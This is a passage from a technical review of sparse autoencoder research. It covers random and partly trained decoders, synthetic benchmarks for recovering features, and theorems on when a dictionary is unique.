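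The same effect can be large in 2,304 dimensions. Suppose Gemma's activations varied equally in half of their dimensions and not at all in the rest. Isotropic atoms would still have an EV of 0.41 with an untrained encoder. On average, half of each atom's squared length would lie in directions where the activations don't vary, and that half could only add error. Covariance-matched atoms would lie entirely in the 1,152 dimensions where the activations do vary. Their typical cosine with an activation would be 1/34 instead of 1/48, and the formula gives an EV of 0.58 for d = 1,152.

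Korznikov and colleagues measured a rise from 0.430 to 0.570 on this layer, so covariance matching helps about as much as halving the number of dimensions. On Llama-3-8B, the covariance-matched score of 0.426 corresponds to about 2,400 of the 4,096 dimensions. These are only equivalents, because the variance in real activations falls off gradually from one direction to the next. Covariance-matched atoms concentrate in the directions with the most variance, leaving fewer to describe the rest.

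For BatchTopK SAEs, covariance matching closes 33% of the gap between isotropic and trained atoms on layer 12 of Gemma, 31% on layer 19 and 29% on Llama. The covariance measures how much the activations vary in each direction, but not which directions tend to be active together or alone. Trained atoms can use that structure, as sampled image patches did on whitened data.

### Letting the atoms turn a little

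Korznikov and colleagues also trained what they call a soft-frozen decoder. Its atoms start in isotropic random directions and can move during training, but the cosine between each atom and its starting direction must stay at or above a limit, usually 0.8. After every training step, the procedure projects any atom whose cosine has fallen below the limit back to it.

To see how much the limit matters, they varied it for a BatchTopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma at an L0 of 160. The table also includes their results for the strictly frozen isotropic decoder. Probing accuracy measures how well the single most relevant latent identifies a concept such as sentiment, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without altering others.

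| Lowest cosine allowed | Largest turn | EV | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strictly frozen) | 0° | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit (fully trained) | – | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

The first 18 degrees of movement raise the EV by 0.26. This is 62% of the gap between frozen and trained atoms, and nearly twice the gain from covariance matching. The pattern is similar in the other layers. With the usual limit of 0.8, the soft-frozen decoder closes 84% of the gap on layer 19 and 80% on Llama.

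Korznikov and colleagues point out that the scores in the two right-hand columns change little between limits of 0.80 and 0.95, while the EV drops. They conclude that these tests are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The editing score does fall, however, to 0.562 with the strictly frozen decoder, whose atoms cannot move at all. The probing score shows no such drop, and its differences are small compared with the variation between training runs.

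### The lazy-training account

Korznikov and colleagues designed the soft-frozen decoder to test whether ordinary SAEs undergo lazy training, in which a network reduces its loss a great deal while its weights stay close to their random starting values. They suggest that SAEs reach good reconstruction through tiny adjustments to random directions, without discovering new ones.

Their evidence comes from tracking an unconstrained JumpReLU SAE during training. After 5% of the steps, its EV was already 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most atoms had turned little from their starting directions. After 10%, the EV was 0.82. The text gives cosines with the starting directions near 0.8 at that point, while the figure caption gives a concentration near 1.0. The difference matters because a cosine of 0.8 means an atom has turned 37 degrees. The remaining training matters too, since raising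 the EV from 0.80 to 0.86 removes 30% of the variance that was still unexplained.

They add a calculation about the features that a soft-frozen decoder could represent. The directions open to one atom form a cap on the sphere around its starting point. For the decoder to contain an atom pointing exactly along some feature, the feature must lie inside at least one of the caps. The chance that a given direction falls inside one particular cap is at most

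exp(−dτ²/2)

where τ is the lowest cosine allowed. With d = 2,304 and τ = 0.8 this is about 10⁻³²⁰. Multiplying by the 73,728 atoms gives an upper bound of about 5 × 10⁻³¹⁶ on the chance that any cap contains the feature.

Korznikov and colleagues infer that the soft-frozen decoder is very unlikely to align with a feature any better than its random start did, so its good scores must come from combining nearly fixed random directions efficiently. They call this formal evidence that good scores on standard metrics don't require learning meaningful directions. Elsewhere in the paper, they present the mechanism as a hypothesis they haven't confirmed.

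### An atom can learn a good deal within 37 degrees

The bound is correct, but it only shows that an atom can't turn all the way to a feature. The atom can still get much closer to the feature than it would be by chance.

Let r be an atom's random starting direction and f any direction perpendicular to it. The atom

w = 0.8r + 0.6f

has length one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine with r is 0.8, so it satisfies the limit, and its cosine with f is 0.6. Training can choose f freely. The typical cosine by chance is about 0.02, so a value of 0.6 would be 29 standard deviations out. For a single feature direction, an atom at cosine 0.6 captures 36% of the squared length, over 800 times as much as a typical random atom.

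The stricter limits also leave room for learning. An atom can reach a cosine of at most √(1 − τ²) with a chosen direction perpendicular to its starting one, which is 0.44 for a limit of 0.90 and 0.31 for 0.95. Training can also start from an atom that is already slightly aligned with the feature. The best-aligned of 73,728 random atoms has a cosine of about 0.09 with a given feature, and turning it as far as a limit of 0.8 allows raises this to 0.67.

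Several atoms can do better together. If n atoms all tilt towards f as far as the limit allows, their learned parts add up along f while their random parts point in unrelated directions and partly cancel. The sum captures a share of f's squared length equal to

n(1 − τ²) / (n(1 − τ²) + τ²)

At a limit of 0.8, this is 36% for one atom, 74% for five and 85% for ten. At 0.95, ten atoms still capture 52%. An SAE with 160 active atoms can't use ten for every feature, but it could use ten for each of the few directions in which activations vary most. This would explain how a decoder that can turn by only 18 degrees reaches an EV of 0.691.

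The strictly frozen decoder is also evidence against the claim that nearly fixed random directions are enough. It has the same random starting directions and a trained encoder but reaches only 0.430. The additional 0.355 at a limit of 0.8 appears only when the atoms can move, so it depends on how training changes their directions.

The atoms may turn towards meaningful features or only towards the directions of greatest variance, and these results don't show which. The latter would raise the EV without giving each latent a meaning. To find out, one could subtract each atom's starting direction and compare the remainder with the principal components and with the atoms of a fully trained SAE. Until someone does this, the soft-frozen decoder is better described as a partly trained dictionary than a random one.

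### Random coordinates with learned values

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) restricts the decoder differently. Each atom can use only a small random set of coordinates, fixed before training, and training sets the values at those coordinates. The name comes from expander graphs, in which any small group of atoms touches many different coordinates. The method is mainly meant to save storage, but it also separates the random part of the dictionary (which coordinates each atom uses) from the learned part (the values at those coordinates).

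If each atom may use only q of the d coordinates, its cosine with a feature direction spread evenly over all d is at most √(q/d). We can use this bound to compare the restriction with the soft-frozen decoder. An atom with 50 of 512 coordinates can reach a cosine of 0.31, the same as under a soft-frozen limit of 0.95. An atom with 200 can reach 0.62, slightly more than under a limit of 0.8.

Mendoza-Smith trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms, 64 of them active, on a 512-dimensional layer of Pythia-70M. The table gives the relative error, which is the length of the error divided by the length of the activation. It also gives the share of the language model's performance that remains when the reconstruction replaces the activation, where 0 is the result of replacing the activation with zeros.

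| Learned values per atom | Relative error | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.541 | 0.817 |
| 50 | 0.489 | 0.859 |
| 200 | 0.415 | 0.902 |
| 512 (ordinary SAE) | 0.342 | 0.947 |

Squaring the relative errors gives the unexplained share of squared length, roughly 29% with seven values per atom and 12% for the ordinary SAE. These shares aren't comparable with EV, because they include the activations' average in what has to be explained. On a 2,048-dimensional layer of Qwen2.5-3B, using seven values per atom left about 58% unexplained, against 24% for the ordinary SAE. It still recovered 84% as much of the language model's performance as the ordinary SAE did.

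The results depend on which coordinates the atoms use. In one control on Pythia-70M, Mendoza-Smith kept 200 values per atom but confined the atoms to separate blocks of coordinates. The relative error rose from 0.415 to 0.518, and the share of atoms that never switched on rose from 0.7% to 6.2%. In another control, he first trained an ordinary SAE, kept the 200 largest entries of each atom and trained again. This lowered the error to 0.363, so coordinates chosen from the data work better than random ones, but this method needs a second round of training.

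These dictionaries can also be used to measure the amortisation gap directly. With the Pythia-70M decoders held fixed, replacing the trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit cut the relative error by 15% to 25%, or the squared error by roughly 28% to 44%. On larger models, the improvement was greatest for the most restricted atoms. With seven values per atom, matching pursuit raised the performance recovered from 0.828 to 0.901 on Qwen and from 0.608 to 0.726 on Llama-3.2-1B. The gains fell to 0.014 and 0.040 with 102 values per atom.

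An ordinary SAE with 240 atoms has as many learned decoder values as a dictionary of 16,384 atoms with 30 learned values each. With trained encoders, the small dictionary did better on both models, recovering 0.906 against 0.894 on Qwen and 0.767 against 0.707 on Llama. With matching pursuit, the differences shrank to less than 0.01, and the large, restricted dictionary came out slightly ahead on Qwen. A one-pass encoder therefore makes the restricted dictionaries look worse than they are. If the same is true of fully random atoms, part of the gap between frozen and trained decoders is due to the encoder. Matching pursuit is much slower, however, processing about 13,000 tokens per second compared with 1.8 million for the trained encoder.

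## Can a dictionary reconstruct well and still miss the true features?

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still miss the true features. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers test this on synthetic activations, which they make by adding up feature directions they chose. They train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations alone and compare its atoms with those directions. In one such test, an SAE that explained 67% of the variance found only 3 of 3,200 features.

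### Three SAE types scored what random atoms would score

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. This is 32 features per dimension, the same ratio as in the dictionaries they trained on language models. Earlier synthetic tests typically had about two per dimension, which makes the features easier to find. Korznikov and colleagues made each activation by summing about 20 features, with strengths close to 1. They gave the SAEs 3,200 atoms and a target L0 of 20, to match the total number of features and the number active at once.

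The team tested BatchTopK, JumpReLU, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct each activation several times, first with a small group of its atoms and then with larger groups that contain the smaller ones. This pushes common, general features into the first group. For each true feature, the team found the atom with the highest cosine. The best of 3,200 random atoms would reach about 0.35. (This figure, like the others below without a named source, is a new calculation.)

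In the first version of the test, all the features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs reached an EV of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any atom. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features.

A dictionary of this size with random atoms and an untrained encoder has a predicted EV of 0.62 with common scaling and 0.67 with least squares. Three of the four SAEs therefore scored about what a dictionary with no information about the data would score. The activations in this test vary almost equally in every direction, so the atoms had little to learn except the features.

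The match with 0.67 is only approximate. The prediction is coarse in 100 dimensions, and a trained encoder can exceed it, as the encoders for the satellite embeddings did. A frozen random decoder might therefore score higher than 0.67 on this data, and training an encoder for one would test this directly.

### Knowing the true features would barely have raised the score

With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, interference is severe. Suppose an SAE used the true features as both its atoms and its encoder rows. An active feature's score would average 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.44 due to interference from the other active features. The scores of the 3,180 inactive features would average 0 with about the same spread, and some would exceed 1 by chance. Keeping the 20 highest scores would select about 7 right atoms and 13 wrong ones.

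This SAE would have an EV of roughly 0.69 with common scaling, compared with 0.62 for random atoms. Replacing a random dictionary with the true one would therefore raise EV by only about 0.07, so the training loss only weakly favors the true features for a one-pass encoder of this kind. The TopK result shows that training can still find them. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to the hard limit on the number of active atoms, which leaves fewer alternative ways to represent the data.

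The test is also harder than it looks from the number of features per dimension. By the Donoho–Tanner threshold, L1 minimisation can typically recover non-negative codes with up to about 16 active atoms at this size, and these activations have 20, so even someone who knew all 3,200 directions would often fail to work out which were active. The Gemma-sized dictionary has 0.07 active atoms per dimension, compared with 0.20 here. The results show that SAEs can reach an EV of 0.67 while recovering almost none of the true features, but they probably overstate how badly the same SAEs would do with sparser data.

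### Frequent features dominate the average

In the second version of the test, some features were much more common than others, as seems to be true of language models. The most common appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about 3 of every million. All four SAE types reached an EV of 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. Matryoshka recovered slightly more of the moderately common features but missed some of the most common ones.

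Explained variance (EV) gives more weight to common features because it averages squared error over activations. If features are independent and have similar strengths, each contributes to the variance roughly in proportion to how often it appears. Missing a feature that appears in 6% of activations would then lower EV about 20,000 times as much as missing one that appears in 3 per million.

Korznikov and colleagues spread the feature frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each group's share of the variance is easy to calculate. The most common 7% of features account for half of the variance, the most common 9% for 59%, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. The rarer half of the dictionary, 1,600 features, contributes about 0.7%. An SAE that reconstructed every common feature perfectly and ignored those 1,600 would have an EV of 0.993, so a researcher looking for a rare feature could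 learn almost nothing from the score about whether it was missing.

Training has the same bias because it minimises the same average. An atom that fits a mixture of common features helps reconstruct many more activations than one that matches a rare feature.

All four had the same EV, even though TopK found features that could account for nearly all of the variance and the others found features that could account for 50–60% at most. The interference calculation suggests that this is because, at this density, a one-pass encoder can't make much use of the right atoms even when it has them.

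### A larger benchmark with related features

The features in that test were independent of one another. In real text, some properties tend to occur together and some imply others, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger synthetic benchmark with such relationships. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active. They arranged 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. A feature lower in a tree can be active only when its parent, the feature directly above it, is active, and features that share a parent cannot be active together. They also made some features more likely to occur together across trees.

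Korznikov and colleagues trained their own SAEs on this benchmark. The table gives the EV and the feature similarity, which is the highest cosine between each true feature and any learned atom, averaged over the true features. Random atoms would have a similarity of roughly 0.13 to 0.15.

| SAE type | EV, 20 active atoms | EV, 100 active atoms | Similarity, 20 active atoms | Similarity, 100 active atoms |
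|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.947 | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.889 | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.891 | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.840 | 0.309 | 0.375 |

The BatchTopK SAE with 100 active atoms explained 89% of the variance, but the atom closest to a typical feature had a cosine similarity of 0.489 with it. An atom at that angle captures 24% of the feature's squared length. The TopK SAE with 20 active atoms explained nearly the same share of the variance, 89.7%, with a much higher cosine similarity of 0.644.

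Korznikov and colleagues present these results as confirming that good reconstruction doesn't imply good recovery of the true features. The table shows that EV alone doesn't tell us how good an SAE's atoms are, but it gives much less evidence that EV ranks SAEs wrongly. Ranking the eight SAEs by EV gives almost the same order as ranking them by similarity. Only BatchTopK and JumpReLU with 100 active atoms change places, and they are nearly tied on both scores.

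Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that ranking SAEs by EV can also fail to rank them by how closely their atoms match the true features. They trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms, fewer than the number of true features, because they expect that real language models also have more features than any SAE has atoms. They varied the L0 from 15 to 45 and matched each atom with a different true feature. Matryoshka SAEs had the atoms closest to the true features despite their poor EV. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose atoms one at a time, had the highest EV, but their atoms matched the true features poorly.

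The two groups therefore disagree about Matryoshka SAEs, which come last in Korznikov and colleagues' table. They may disagree because they measured similarity differently. Averaging over all true features penalises a dictionary for features it has too few atoms to represent, while matching each atom with one feature doesn't. Training settings could also matter, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the weakness of their Matryoshka SAEs at low L0 to atoms that never switch on.

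They also tested each latent as a detector for its matching feature, using the F1 score, which is high only if the latent responds to most occurrences of the feature and to little else. The best SAEs reached about 0.88. Logistic regression, trained on labels marking when each feature is active, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect those features almost perfectly, but the SAEs didn't extract all of it.

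### A better search can raise EV while the atoms get worse

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the same features overlap more. With 25 active atoms, EV fell for most SAE types as the overlap increased, but it rose for Matching Pursuit SAEs, even though their atoms became less similar to the true features and their latents became worse detectors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe this as overfitting to the noise that superposition creates.

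Approximation theory predicts that a search becomes more effective in fewer dimensions, whatever the atoms mean. Picking one atom from each of 25 equal groups in a dictionary of 4,096 random atoms would give an EV of about 0.11 in 1,536 dimensions, 0.21 in 768 and 0.52 in 256. A Matching Pursuit SAE should do better because it can search the whole dictionary at every step and also trains its atoms. With fewer dimensions, it depends less on the true features to reconstruct well.

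This complicates the case for stronger encoders. O'Neill and colleagues found that a stronger encoder recovered more of the true codes, but they had fixed the dictionary at the true features. A Matching Pursuit SAE learns its dictionary while it searches. The search can compensate for wrong atoms, which reduces the pressure on training to correct them.

Good scores on other tests don't guarantee good atoms either. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs of five types on the same synthetic features and scored them on versions of standard SAE tests. In one test, a classifier used up to 16 latents to tell whether a particular feature was active. It was over 99% accurate for almost every SAE, although the average cosine between their atoms and the matching true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Scores generally rose with the quality of the atoms before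 leveling off, so the test is useful up to that point but can't separate good dictionaries from very good ones.

Another test measures how well a researcher can remove an unwanted association from a classifier by switching off latents. Chanin included a perfect SAE, whose atoms are the true features and whose code gives their correct strengths. Eleven of the 35 trained SAEs outscored it. With 500 latents switched off instead of 10, SAEs with better atoms tended to score lower.

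### With too few active atoms, mixtures beat the truth

When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations between features, explained variance rose and the latents became slightly worse detectors. An SAE can exploit correlations by combining features that often occur together into one atom. Their earlier paper, *Sparse but Wrong*, shows that this happens whenever the SAE's L0 is lower than the true number of active features.

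A small invented example shows why. Two features point along the axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the activations are (1, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the features occur together in half of them. We can compare the true atoms with the tilted pair (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), allowing only non-negative coefficients and setting the biases to zero.

| Atoms allowed per activation | Mean squared error, true atoms | Mean squared error, tilted atoms |
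|---|---|---|
| One | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Two | 0 | 0.18 |

With one active atom, the true atoms reconstruct (1, 0) and (0, 1) exactly but miss one of the two features in (1, 1), which gives a squared error of 1. The tilted atoms have an error of 0.36 on each single feature and 0.04 on the pair. Because the pair is more common, the average squared error is lower for the tilted atoms, even though they mix the two features. If two atoms can be active, the true atoms have the lower error because they reconstruct all three inputs exactly.

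*Sparse but Wrong* demonstrates the effect with 50 features in 100 dimensions, where 11 are active on average and some tend to occur together. The features are perpendicular, so superposition plays no part. At an L0 of 11, a BatchTopK SAE learned all the features correctly. At an L0 of 5, the researchers compared a trained SAE with one whose encoder and decoder they had set to the true features. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, 44% lower than the correct one's 4.88, although nearly all its atoms were mixtures of features.

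An SAE can move away from the true features even when it starts at them. In a smaller test with five features, two of them active on average, the researchers started an SAE at the true features and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four, and the atoms for those four all picked up a component of it. When the researchers reversed the correlations, the atoms picked up a negative component instead. This happens because, by a theorem in the paper, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error when the L0 is below the true value, so some small change to it always reduces the loss.

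Too high an L0 also produced mixtures, but many atoms were still correct. An SAE that started training at an L0 of 20 and gradually moved down to 11 learned the right features, while one that started at 2 and moved up to 11 kept many wrong ones.

This result undermines the common practice of comparing SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the lower curve. In this test, the SAE with the true features had a higher error than the trained SAE at every L0 below the true L0. A researcher using such a plot could therefore reject a training method that recovers the true features.

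For language models, the true L0 is unknown. *Sparse but Wrong* proposes checking the average absolute cosine between pairs of atoms, since atoms that contain the same features overlap more. In the synthetic tests, this average was lowest at the true L0. On one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply as the L0 dropped below about 200. The SAEs were also best at classifying text from a few latents when the L0 was around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. Korznikov and colleagues used 160 for most of their Gemma comparisons, which is closer to 200 but may still be slightly low. But the minimum is broad on some layers, so this method is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the right one.

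### Replacing the encoder does not repair a wrong dictionary

The failures described so far could come from the encoder, the dictionary or both. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) separated these causes. They mixed sparse synthetic features into fewer dimensions than there were features, then compared SAEs with FISTA, an algorithm that solves the L1 problem from scratch for each activation. They scored each method by how well its estimates correlated with the true feature strengths.

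With the true dictionary, FISTA was close to perfect. The correlation stayed at 0.95 or above as the number of features grew from 50 to 10,000, although the paper's conclusion gives a lower minimum of 0.83 across all scales. The activations therefore contained enough information for a standard algorithm to recover the features.

They then kept a trained SAE's decoder fixed and replaced its encoder with FISTA, which hardly improved the codes. Starting FISTA from the SAE's code instead of from zero made no meaningful difference. The SAE's atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions, and no choice of coefficients could turn them into the true features.

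Mendoza-Smith improved reconstruction by replacing trained encoders with matching pursuit. This doesn't conflict with the result from Barin-Pacela and colleagues, who measured recovery. A better search finds a closer approximation in almost any dictionary, but it finds the true code only if the dictionary contains the true atoms or something close to them.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried classical dictionary learning, which alternates between solving for the codes with FISTA and updating the atoms. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, ten of them active, the correlation rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once the method had 1,000 training examples. SAEs didn't catch up even with more data. At larger scales, the classical method failed too. With 5,000 features, its atoms had a cosine of only about 0.25 with the true ones, and its codes were about as inaccurate as those of the SAEs. The encoder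 is therefore not the only obstacle, because the classical method also has difficulty finding the atoms.

The errors mattered most when features appeared in new combinations. In one test, the researchers left certain combinations of features out of the training data, then tried to detect a single feature in activations containing those combinations. FISTA with the true dictionary was about 97% accurate. For up to 500 features, classical dictionary learning reached 92%, compared with 83% for a linear classifier trained directly on the activations. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over that classifier. An SAE can reconstruct familiar combinations with atoms that mix their features, and those atoms may respond wrongly when one of the features appears without the others.

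The researchers also looked for the point at which recovery becomes possible. In their tests, it came when the number of dimensions reached about

d = 2k ln(m/k)

By this rule, Korznikov and colleagues' first test would need about 203 dimensions, but it had 100. A dictionary of the Gemma size with 160 active atoms would need about 1,960, and the activations have 2,304. This is another reason to think the failure in 100 dimensions was partly due to crowded features. Crowding doesn't explain the SAEs' failures in the other tests, where FISTA with the true dictionary or a labelled classifier succeeded on the same activations.

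### How far synthetic results carry over

All of these experiments start from activations that really are sums of fixed directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reasonably treat their benchmark as a minimum test that an SAE should pass before anyone expects it to work on a language model. They go further when they attribute the bottleneck to SAE designs and training rather than to the assumption that features are directions. Their results show that SAEs can fail when the assumption holds, but the assumption could also fail in a real model, where some concepts may form circles or other curved shapes instead of single directions.

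The researchers also have to guess how many features there are, how common each one is and how strongly they are related. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their main test leaves out correlations, and argue that adding them would only make recovery harder. This isn't certain, because SynthSAEBench has correlations and hierarchies, and a BatchTopK SAE with 20 active atoms still did considerably better than chance on it, with a similarity of 0.322 compared with about 0.14 for chance. But SynthSAEBench also has only about 0.04 active features per dimension, a fifth as many as the first test, and this difference may matter more than the correlations.

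TopK's success on synthetic data is the hardest result to apply to real networks. TopK had the best recovery in both of Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic tests and the best similarity on SynthSAEBench. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, however, TopK SAEs with frozen or partly frozen components remained competitive with a fully trained TopK SAE, and the same was true of the other SAE types. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage is an artefact of the synthetic setup.

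The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. They compared the Gemma SAEs by explained variance, interpretability, probing and editing, but they argue elsewhere in the paper that these scores can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. If so, similar scores also can't show that a trained TopK SAE has missed them. TopK may or may not recover more of Gemma's features than BatchTopK does, and we can't tell without a list of those features.

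## When would good reconstruction prove that the right features were found?

If activations are exact sums of a few features, and the features occur in varied enough combinations, only one dictionary of the right size can reconstruct all the activations perfectly at the same sparsity. Perfect reconstruction would then identify the features, even without a list of them to check against. Later theorems allow some reconstruction error, but very little. With 160 active atoms, one general theorem allows an error of at most 0.035% of an activation's squared length. The SAEs trained by Korznikov and colleagues left 11% to 20% of the variance unexplained.

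### Exact reconstruction can determine the dictionary

In dictionary learning, we know only the signals y = Ds and have to find both the dictionary D and the codes s. We can always reorder the atoms along with their coefficients, or double an atom's length and halve its coefficients, without changing the signals. A dictionary can therefore be unique only up to order and scale.

The theorems require D to produce different signals from different k-sparse codes. Otherwise, even someone who knew D couldn't tell which code had produced a signal. Two k-sparse codes differ in at most 2k entries, so the condition holds when the spark of D, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, is greater than 2k. Random directions in d dimensions have a spark of d + 1, the highest possible for an overcomplete dictionary. For the Gemma-sized dictionary, the spark is 2,305, far above the 320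 it has to exceed when codes have 160 active atoms.

In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove that this condition is enough if the data contain sufficiently many signals from every combination of k atoms. Any dictionary of m atoms that reproduces all the signals exactly, using at most k atoms for each, must then be the original, except that its atoms may be reordered and rescaled. An earlier theorem by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein also placed conditions on the alternative dictionary and its codes. Hillar and Sommer's theorem doesn't need those conditions, which is useful because SAE training does not enforce them.

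A small example has three atoms in two dimensions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with one active at a time. The activations lie on three lines through the origin. No two atoms are parallel, so the spark is 3, which is greater than 2k = 2. Any other three-atom dictionary that reconstructs the activations with one active atom must have exactly one atom along each line. If two atoms can be active at once, 2k is 4 and the dictionary is no longer unique, because any two non-parallel atoms can reproduce every point in the plane.

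For larger k, the proof uses subspaces. Signals built from the same k atoms lie in a k-dimensional subspace. With enough of these signals, some k of them must be built from the same set of atoms in the rival dictionary, and those atoms must span the same subspace. The original atoms lie where the subspaces intersect, just as two planes in space meet along a line.

The right dictionary can look meaningless. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which a random matrix compressed small image patches to half their size. The dictionary learned from the compressed patches looked random, but correlating the codes with the original patches produced the familiar striped edge patterns that sparse coding finds in natural images.

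### Features that always occur together

Spark depends only on the dictionary, but uniqueness also depends on which features occur together. Suppose three features point along the axes of three-dimensional space. The first two always occur together, with varying positive strengths, and the third always occurs alone. Every activation then has the form (a, b, 0) or (0, 0, c).

We can replace the first two atoms with (1, −0.2, 0) and (−0.2, 1, 0). The new pair spans the same plane and reconstructs every activation exactly, with non-negative coefficients and no additional active atoms. More data of the same kind would not help us tell the two pairs apart. If the third feature sometimes occurred with only the first, and sometimes with only the second, the activations would fill three planes, which intersect in pairs along the three feature directions.

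*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) gives a general version of this condition. For each feature, the combinations that contain it must have no other feature in common. A small number of combinations can meet this requirement. If nine features are arranged in a three-by-three grid and each activation uses the three features in one row or one column, each feature is the only one shared by its row and its column, so six combinations are enough, out of the 84 possible sets of three.

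The number of signals is a bigger obstacle. One of Hillar and Sommer's theorems requires k + 1 random signals from every combination. For the Gemma-sized dictionary, this is about 10⁴⁹⁶ signals (calculated for this report, as are later figures not attributed to a paper), while Korznikov and colleagues trained on 5 × 10⁸ tokens. Garfinkle and Hillar's proof requires as few as m combinations, but so many signals from each that the total is even larger, about 10⁵⁰¹. In their simulations of small problems, a small fraction of the theoretical number was usually enough.

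### How small the error must be

Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem also covers imperfect reconstruction. Suppose a rival dictionary reconstructs every signal to within a distance ε. If

ε < L₂ / C₁

then, after reordering and rescaling, each original atom has a partner in the rival dictionary within a distance C₁ε. (This is for dictionaries of equal size.) L₂ measures how far apart the most similar atoms are. C₁ depends on the dictionary, the signals and the combinations in which features occur.

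To find the largest error the theorem could ever tolerate, we can give both constants their most favourable values. For atoms of length one, L₂ is at most 1/√2. When k is at least 2, each feature has to occur in at least two combinations, which makes C₁ at least 3√k divided by the length of the shortest signal, ‖y‖. Combining these gives

ε² / ‖y‖² < 1 / (18k)

At k = 160, the limit is 1/2,880, or 0.035%. The theorem barely applies at that limit, and an atom could still be off by about 0.7. To guarantee that every atom is within 0.1, or about 6 degrees, the error would have to be below 0.0007%. The trained SAEs' unexplained variance is more than 300 times the 0.035% limit.

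Explained variance is also the wrong kind of measure for this theorem because it averages the error over signals, while the theorem limits the error on every signal. Suppose 73,728 perpendicular features occur one at a time and equally often, and a dictionary gets all of them right except two, which it merges into a single atom halfway between them. It misses half the squared length whenever one of those two occurs, but its average error is only 0.0014%, so its EV would round to 0.99999. Garfinkle and Hillar use the same kind of merged atom to show that the theorem's limit on ε can't be relaxed in general.

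Their conditions are sufficient, and they leave open how far the conditions could be weakened. They also point out that random noise may do much less harm than the theorem's worst case. An SAE's error isn't just random noise, though, because training can favour mixtures of features, as in *Sparse but Wrong*.

### Agreement between training runs

Even without a list of the true features, we can train an SAE twice and compare the two dictionaries. If they differ substantially, they can't both be correct.

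*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves a theorem about this kind of agreement. The theorem replaces RIP with a condition on only the combinations of atoms that occur in the data, which researchers can estimate from samples. If two SAEs meet this condition, reconstruct essentially every activation with small error and use varied enough combinations of atoms, their dictionaries and codes are nearly the same. The remaining differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does, but the theorem gives no numerical limit on them at an error of, say, 15%.

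The team trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms on 768-dimensional data, using both synthetic data and activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M. The Pythia SAEs had 40 active atoms. The signed version allows negative coefficients. The last version also encourages active atoms to be nearly perpendicular and refines its codes over five steps. Atom similarity is the average absolute cosine between matched atoms from two runs. It would be about 0.13 for random dictionaries. Code overlap is the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

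| Data | SAE version | Squared error | Atom similarity | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 |
| Synthetic | Signed | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 |
| Synthetic | Signed, multi-step | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | Signed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Pythia-160M | Signed, multi-step | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

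On the synthetic data, nearly perfect reconstruction came with nearly perfect agreement, as the theorem predicts. The true codes there had both positive and negative entries, which put TopK at a disadvantage. On Pythia, the version with the lowest error had the least agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to training difficulties. At errors of 15% to 18%, slightly better reconstruction evidently doesn't always bring the dictionary closer to a unique answer.

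The TopK results on Pythia also show that similar dictionaries can produce quite different codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for some dictionaries, because a second encoder can always match the first one's accuracy while activating different atoms.

Agreement between training runs is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because two runs can both learn the same mixture of features that usually occur together.

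### Assumptions that activations may break

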